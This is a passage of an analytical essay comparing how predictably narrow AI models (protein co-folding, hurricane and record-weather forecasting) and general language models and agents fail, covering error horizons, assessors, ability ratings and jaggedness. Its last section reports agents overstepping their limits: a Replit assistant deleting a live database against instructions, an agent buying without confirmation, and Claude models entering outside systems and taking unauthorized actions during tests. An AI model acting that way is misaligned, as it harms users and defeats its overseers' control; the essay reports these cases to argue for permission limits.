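Masters and colleagues tested whether co-folding models respond to the physics of a binding site. They started with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They tried three ways of altering the 11 residues that hold ATP in place, and used four models to predict where the ATP would go.

In the first version, the researchers replaced all 11 residues with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds the ATP. All four models still placed the ATP in the pocket. In the second, they filled the pocket with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water. Some models shifted the ATP, but it stayed in or near the pocket, sometimes overlapping the protein's atoms. In the third, they replaced each residue with one that has roughly opposite properties, and the models again kept the ATP in its original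 site.

The glycine version is weaker evidence than it looks. Masters and colleagues also ran physics simulations, in which ATP was bound 61% of the time with the normal protein and 42% of the time with the glycine version, so a model that left the ATP there wasn't clearly wrong. With the other two versions, ATP was bound 0% of the time in the simulations, so predictions that left it there were badly wrong.

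The researchers then altered 285 complexes to destroy their binding sites and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Among its high-confidence predictions, it had placed the molecule correctly in 78% of the unaltered complexes. After the changes, it still put the molecule in the original place in 42% to 52%, depending on the type of change, which is between half and two-thirds as often as before.

A likely reason is that these models look up related proteins before they predict. Changing a few residues hardly affects which relatives the search finds, so much of the model's input stays the same. Distance from the training data doesn't help predict this failure, because the altered protein is nearly identical to a familiar one. Most measures would put it well inside the boundary, even though the change has a large effect on the molecule.

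This failure takes a predictable form, in which the molecule stays where similar molecules usually sit, but the complexes it affects are not predictable. Masters and colleagues looked for traits that would identify these complexes, including the protein's family, the number of related training examples, the pocket's size and the molecule's weight. None of them did, and confidence made little difference either.

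Natural mutations rarely replace a whole binding site, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary proteins. They matter more to people who design new proteins or study mutations, and *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* raises a similar concern. The models have a milder form of the problem with natural proteins. In *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes*, they placed many molecules correctly on a protein called Mac1 but missed the rare cases in which the protein changed shape.

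### Hurricanes removed from the training data

AI weather models are also narrow. Most of them learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1979 that combines observations with a physical model. They use the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state six or twelve hours later, then use that prediction as input for the next step.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a boundary in the training data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The researchers trained one set of FourCastNet models on all the data from 1979 to 2015. For a second set, they removed every moment when air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly means every moment with a Category 3, 4 or 5 storm. For a third set, they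 removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms, so the amount of training data can't explain any difference between the second and third sets.

They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, including Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. In nearly all forecasts from the models trained with strong storms, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5, although about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms had Lee weakening first, and then kept its pressure above 980 for five days. These models predicted a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing in their output indicated the error.

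The same thing happened across the 20 storms. Even when a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the model weakened it toward the intensities it was trained on. Anyone who knew what the researchers had removed could have predicted the direction of the error. The standard tests would not have revealed it, because the models were about equally accurate on global weather, on weaker storms and on the paths of the strong ones.

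Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from the training data one ocean basin at a time. Models trained without strong western Pacific storms could still forecast some of them, apparently because they had learned from storms in the Atlantic and elsewhere. For three of the 13 Pacific storms tested, they did about as well as models trained on all the data. Models trained without strong Atlantic storms also forecast those storms much better than models trained without any strong tropical storms.

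The training data without strong tropical storms still contained many equally low pressures, from winter storms farther from the equator. Those examples didn't help, probably because winter storms work differently. A forecaster who checked only whether the training data included pressures as low as Lee's would therefore have put Lee inside the boundary. A useful measure of distance has to account for how a storm works as well as how strong it is. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, which may be a real example of the same transfer. GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, forecast the rainfall well, perhaps because it had learned from similar events in other regions.

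Checking the forecasts against physics wouldn't have identified the bad ones either. In a real cyclone, the pressure difference that pulls air inward roughly balances the outward forces on the rotating wind. Within about 200 kilometers of the center, the forecasts lacked this balance whether or not the model's training data included strong storms.

### Records in heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on real record-breaking weather and compared them with HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They used about 249,000 cases from 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a place on land broke its record for that month. A single heatwave can supply many of these cases because it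 breaks records at neighboring places.

Across all weather, the AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES, but HRES was better on records at nearly every forecast length. The AI models underestimated heat and wind records and predicted temperatures that were too high for cold records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the new value beat the old record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in training. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but by much less. The three AI models tended to miss the same records, so comparing their forecasts would give little warning.

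A forecaster can't easily correct even a regular error with a known direction, because no one knows in advance which days will set records. Suppose the record for July is 38°C and, given today's weather map, there is a 20% chance of 42°C and an 80% chance of 37°C. A model trained to minimize squared error will tend to predict the average, 38°C. If the temperature reaches 42°C, that forecast is 4 degrees too low. But if the forecaster adds 4 degrees whenever the map looks like this, the forecast will be 5 degrees too high 80% of the time, and the average squared error will rise from 4 to 20.

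In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object that judging the models only on record days favors HRES, because the three AI models forecast an average, whereas HRES is a single simulation that can forecast an extreme. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by also comparing HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both forecasts exceeded the record, and HRES still did better.

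Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, which produce many forecasts at once and so give a probability for each outcome. They tested two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat in 2022 against two versions of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, one with a statistical correction and one without.

| Heat records in 2022 | Physics | Physics, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
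|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over physics, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records that occurred for every 100 forecast, three days ahead | 148 | 72 | 94–96 | 97 |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Both AI ensembles beat even the corrected physics ensemble, and their probabilities for records were about right. Zhang and colleagues had expected AI ensembles to have much the same trouble with records, because they learn from the same history, but this seems to have been wrong for heat.

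The result depends partly on the reference data. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead of the European Centre's operational data, the AI ensembles lost most of their advantage, and on some measures they did worse than the physics ensemble. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations again favored the AI ensembles. The study covers only heat in a single year, and it doesn't rule out poor forecasts when records are broken by far larger margins.

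### Correcting an error of known direction

The table also shows what a workable correction can do. The physics ensemble has a bias that forecasters can see on ordinary days, because real temperatures are above all of its forecasts much more often than below all of them. The correction replaces the ensemble with a bell curve whose mean and variance are

mean = a + b·m + a seasonal term, and variance = γ + δ·s²,

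where m is the ensemble's average and s² its variance. Wessel and colleagues estimated the other numbers for each place from forecasts made in 2018 and 2019.

Suppose the ensemble averages 36°C with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the record is 38°C. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, the chance of a record is about 2%. Now suppose that past forecasts for this place were half a degree too cool and that their errors were twice as large as the ensemble's spread. Without the seasonal term, the correction has a = 0.5, b = 1, γ = 0 and δ = 4. The corrected forecast has a mean of 36.5°C and a standard deviation of 2 degrees, so the chance of a record rises to about 23%. A city that opens cooling centers when the chance exceeds 10% would now open them.

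In practice the correction went too far. Before the correction, 148 records occurred for every 100 the ensemble predicted. After it, only 72 did. Wessel and colleagues think the bell curve gives too much probability to extreme temperatures. Knowing the direction of the error on ordinary days wasn't enough to get its size right for records.

Correction also requires forecasts that still vary with the real value. The FourCastNet models trained without strong storms rarely forecast pressures much below 980 hectopascals, however strong the real storm became. No formula can distinguish a Category 4 storm from a Category 5 storm if their forecasts look the same.

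### Hurricane forecasting in 2026

AI models have overtaken physics-based models at predicting storm tracks, with some exceptions. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on storms that turned suddenly, which are rare in the training data.

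Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues tested AI ensembles on tropical cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted positions better than the European physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds in the first days of a forecast, while the physics ensemble stayed closer to the reference data. FGN erred in the same direction as the model in Sun and colleagues' experiment, even though FGN had strong storms in its training data.

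Google DeepMind then trained a model on both global weather data and a dedicated cyclone database. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, published in August 2026, reports that the model predicts cyclone tracks as accurately as the best global models do, but more than a day earlier, and that it predicts storm strength better than specialized regional models do. The US National Hurricane Center has received the model's forecasts since June 2025, and forecasters there and at other tropical cyclone centers quickly adopted them.

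The model predicts strength well even though its input is far coarser than the grids of regional models. This suggests that large-scale weather data contain more information about a storm's strength than researchers had recognized.

These results don't show how the model would handle a storm stronger than any in its database. Its developers could get some idea by retraining it without the strongest storms, as Sun and colleagues did with FourCastNet, and checking whether its forecasts of those storms are also too weak.

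## How well the failures of general models can be predicted

A narrow model that fails in ways nobody foresaw may still be the safer choice if general models are even harder to predict. To test whether narrow models fail more predictably, we therefore also need to measure how well people or software can predict which questions a general model will get wrong, and how much harm its errors can do.

### No level of difficulty without errors

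Large language models did badly on this measure in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested 32 models from three families, and the newest model was a 2023 version of GPT-4. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled words, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions and reformatted information. For each question, the researchers estimated how likely people thought an average person was to fail. They sorted the models' answers into correct, wrong and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, hedging and text that didn't answer the question.

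The models made more errors on questions that people found harder, so human difficulty was a useful guide to the general trend. But the models also failed on very easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest ones, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The one clear exception was GPT-4, which was almost perfect on easy science questions. The models lacked what Moros-Daval (2025), in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, calls a "safe operating area", in which a model either answers correctly or declines.

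As developers made the models larger and trained them to follow instructions, accuracy improved, but avoidant answers became rarer and wrong ones more common. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question, and models in general didn't avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones. Users therefore got less warning of errors, though the loss is smaller than it looks because much of the early models' avoidance was stray text, not an admission of ignorance. Even so, stray text warns users that an answer has failed, which they may not notice when the model names a plausible but wrong city.

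When participants judged the models' answers, they often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they recognized as hard. The rate of undetected errors was low only for easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. Most participants weren't experts, so a chemist checking chemistry answers might do better.

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) summarizes other studies of how well people foresee models' errors. In one, people barely beat guessing when they predicted whether GPT-4 would succeed. In another, people who had already used a model expected too much of it, especially with larger models and high stakes. These results are compatible with the trend that Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found, because a strong trend across a wide range of difficulty can still be little help in predicting whether a model will get a single question right.

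### What has changed since

These studies used models that are now very old. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) looked for a safe range in GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. Sato's measure, the zero-error horizon, is the largest problem size up to which a model gets every problem right.

For multiplication, GPT-5.2's horizon was 126. It was right on all 15,876 products of two numbers up to 126, but it answered 10,314 for 127 × 82, when the correct answer is 10,414. On another task, it had to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contained an even or odd number of ones. Its horizon there was four characters, because it got the five-character string 11000 wrong.

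GPT-5.2 had a range in which it made no errors, but few people would have guessed where that range ended. Someone who had watched it write code for simulating fluids would hardly expect it to miscount two ones. Its multiplication error is also harder to notice than a tiny model's. A tiny model in Sato's tests answered 2 for 1 × 1, whereas GPT-5.2's wrong product differs from the right one by a single digit.

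A measured horizon applies only to the way the question was asked. GPT-5.2 had to give only the answer, without a calculator, so an application that can run code may never make these mistakes. In the older Qwen2.5 14B, the horizon for multiplication ranged from 26 to 43 depending on how the question was worded. Accuracy also predicts the horizon poorly. Two larger Qwen2.5 models were both right on 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99, but one made its first error just above 33 and the other just above 42.

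For agents, which carry out tasks with tools instead of only answering questions, accuracy has improved faster than reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months. Reliability rose only slightly over that period, as measured by a score that combines how consistently an agent behaves, how well it copes with small changes, and how well its stated confidence matches its success.

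An agent's consistency limits how well anyone can predict it. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and score consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds in five scores 0. In the last case, even someone who knew everything about the task could predict the next run no better than a coin toss.

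### Asking the model itself

A simple way to predict a model's errors is to ask it how likely it is to succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), GPT, Claude and Llama models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before they tried. They had to estimate without reasoning first, because they might have solved the task while reasoning. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't, so their estimates were of some use for ranking tasks.

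A model's internal activity can be a better guide to whether it will answer correctly than its own estimate. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded this activity after a model had read a question but before it wrote anything. A simple classifier trained on trivia questions predicted success on other kinds of factual question better than the model's stated confidence did. The classifier was much less accurate on questions that required mathematical reasoning.

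The model may have little information about its own limits that other models lack, though. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5 72B was better than Llama 3 70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were right, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions itself. Even when the models had to predict from the questions alone, there was little sign that either had an advantage in predicting its own correctness. Both findings make sense if internal activity mainly reflects how hard a question is for language models in general, which a strong outside model can also estimate.

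Specializing a model doesn't reliably make it better at signaling when it is likely to be wrong. UltraMedical was more overconfident than the general model it was compared with, and when a model learns to abstain from answering questions on one subject, that ability often transfers poorly to another.

### A second model that predicts the first

An assessor is a separate model that predicts how well another model will do on a given input before that model runs. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) contrasts assessors with verifiers, which check finished answers. To build an assessor for a language model, a developer or outside auditor runs the model on many questions with known answers, records which it got right, and trains the assessor on those results. The same approach could work for narrow systems, for example by predicting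 how safely a self-driving car would complete a particular journey.

*PredictaBoard*, by Pacchiardi and colleagues, tests models and assessors in pairs and measures how many questions each pair can safely handle. The assessor estimates the probability that the model will answer each question correctly, and the operator rejects every question below some cut-off. Raising the cut-off usually makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them. The score is the share of questions left when the error rate among them is within a chosen tolerance. The paper doesn't rank assessors alone because that would reward pairing an assessor with a model that always fails, which is perfectly predictable.

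Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and its assessor sorts the questions into three groups.

| Assessor's prediction | Questions | Right | Errors if the operator accepts this group and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to succeed | 40 | 39 | 2.5% |
| Uncertain | 40 | 27 | 17.5% |
| Likely to fail | 20 | 9 | 25% |

An operator can let the model answer 80 of the questions if they tolerate 20% errors, but only 40 if they tolerate 10%.

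Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each of 41 language models with 12 simple assessors, for a total of 492 pairs. Each assessor converted the text of a question into numbers and used them to predict whether the language model would answer correctly. The researchers trained and tested the assessors on separate parts of MMLU-Pro, a collection of 11,383 exam questions.

Most assessors were only slightly better or worse than guessing, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. At an error tolerance of 20%, the best model-assessor pairs could handle a good share of the questions, but the best model was right 75% of the time without an assessor. The share dropped sharply at 10%, and it was close to zero for every pair at tolerances below 5%. Results were worse on 5,761 questions from a different benchmark, and different pairs did best there.

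These results are a low baseline that better assessors might beat. The assessors tested were crude and did not use the models' internal activity, although the benchmark's rules allow it. A model that looks unpredictable today may therefore fail in patterns that these assessors missed.

### Rating questions by the abilities they demand

A more successful way to predict failures starts with what a question requires of the model. In the supplement to a Nature paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) explain that this matters more for general models because no fixed test can resemble everything people ask of them. For a model built for one task, accuracy on a test set was enough to estimate later performance, provided the test resembled real use. The sepsis alarm shows that even a narrow model's test accuracy can mislead when that condition isn't met.

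The 2025 version of the paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rates questions on 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes to complete. A separate rating records how easily someone could guess the answer.

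GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks using written descriptions and examples of each level. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. The researchers then tested 15 language models on all the questions and profiled each model's abilities. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time on questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences.

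In the paper's example of a prediction, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because the question requires a 4 on the second scale, where the model has only a 2. Its high ability on the third scale doesn't make up for this.

To put a number on this, suppose the chance of meeting a demand d with an ability a is

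1 / (1 + exp(−2(a − d))).

With a = 2 and d = 4, the chance is about 2%. If someone rewrote the question to demand only 1 on the second scale, the chance of meeting that demand would rise to 88%. The profile can therefore be used to explain the failure as well as predict it, and someone can test the explanation by changing the question.

For their main results, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a small assessor on the ratings instead of applying a fixed formula. They compared it with two assessors that used the question's text. The table shows average AUROCs, weighted towards the more accurate models.

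| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of what the question demands | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Numbers derived from the words | 0.81 | 0.74 |

When the researchers held back entire benchmarks instead of single tasks, the rating-based assessor's AUROC fell to 0.75, and the other two did much worse. After GPT-4o has rated the questions, training this assessor for one model takes four seconds on a laptop processor, while the fine-tuned language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

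These figures are well above the 0.7 in *PredictaBoard*, but part of the difference probably comes from the questions. Even the simplest assessor in the table, which resembled those in *PredictaBoard*, had an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks. The 63 tasks range from simple to very hard, so an assessor can do well by recognizing which task a question belongs to. The rating method's main advantage is that it loses less accuracy on unfamiliar tasks.

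That loss still matters in practice. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions, and the assessor's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. An operator who tolerates errors in 5% of the model's answers could let it answer about 51% of the questions if the assessor's AUROC is 0.84, 41% if it is 0.81, and only 22% if it is 0.75.

Reasoning models also became harder to predict on new benchmarks, with AUROCs falling by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The researchers suspect that the test had too few questions hard enough for the best models. OpenAI's o1 already got 84% of the questions right, and today's leading models are much stronger, so an assessor for them would need harder questions.

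Microsoft's article *ADeLe* reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. "Accuracy" may loosely refer to AUROC here, because GPT-4o's AUROC in the 2025 version was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. If 88% is the share of correct predictions, it should be compared with the 71% accuracy of an assessor that always predicted success for GPT-4o on these questions.

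### Uneven ability

People often judge what a model can do from what they have seen it do. This works poorly if the model's strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's, which researchers call jaggedness. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose an index to measure it. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of human scores. They limit each result to between −3 and 3 so that one extreme ability doesn't dominate the index, which is the standard deviation of these results across tasks.

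In their example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a math competition where humans averaged 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. It was therefore 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in math. On a set of visual puzzles it was 1.02 below, which gives it an index of 1.50. The newer Gemini 3 Pro was 2.29 above the average in math and 0.47 above in the puzzles, so its index is 0.91.

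By this measure, the newer model is both better and more even. But with only two tests, the index is just half the distance between the two results, so it isn't evidence about Gemini's abilities as a whole. The limit of 3 also becomes a problem as models improve, because a model more than three standard deviations above people on every test would have an index of 0, however much its abilities differed.

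A system's abilities can also be very uneven without being unpredictable. KataGo, for example, can only play Go, and its users know that. A general model accepts requests of every kind, so its users have to guess where it is weak. Morris and colleagues cite research on office work in which how hard a task seemed to people didn't indicate whether AI could do it. Human difficulty may therefore be a better guide to a model's failures within one kind of task, such as addition, than across different kinds.

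### How far the damage can reach

An assessor predicts whether a model will succeed. That isn't enough for an agent, because two failures at the same task can do very different amounts of harm. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. General agents can also cause kinds of harm that nobody listed. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic described how Claude models had entered real outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

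Even a careful measure of harm can miss such cases. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score as

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations),

where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The score counts only violations of rules that someone wrote down beforehand. It can also hide rare disasters. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that causes severe harm in 1% of them. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since an average can conceal rare but catastrophic failures.

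The obvious remedy is to limit a model's permissions in software. Unlike instructions, these limits don't depend on the model's judgment, so they can contain failures that nobody has foreseen, much as KataGo's design does. Replit's assistant was told not to touch the database, but it evidently had the access it needed to delete it. With read-only access, the same mistake would have done no damage.

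Limits on a model's access depend on people setting them correctly. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models in the three incidents it first reported had internet access because of a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. In a separate UK government test, the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, but this permitted more than they wanted to allow, and the model used it for unauthorized actions.

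Narrow training can't fail in quite this way, because KataGo would still produce only moves and estimates even if someone mistakenly connected it to the internet. But the harm an output can do depends on what receives it. If a hospital let the sepsis alarm order drugs automatically, a wrong score would lead to the wrong treatment. Narrow models therefore need limited permissions too, though theirs are much easier to check, because a score from 0 to 100 can trigger only a few actions.

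An agent's permissions are harder to check because harmless actions can combine into a harmful plan. An agent that can use 20 tools and takes ten steps has about 10 trillion possible sequences of tools, before counting what it does with each. Testers can examine every tool but not every sequence. An operator can give a general model a limit close to KataGo's by letting it choose only from a fixed list of harmless outputs, as in the tests where Claude sorted customers' requests. The model then keeps its broad knowledge but can't do most of the work people want agents for.
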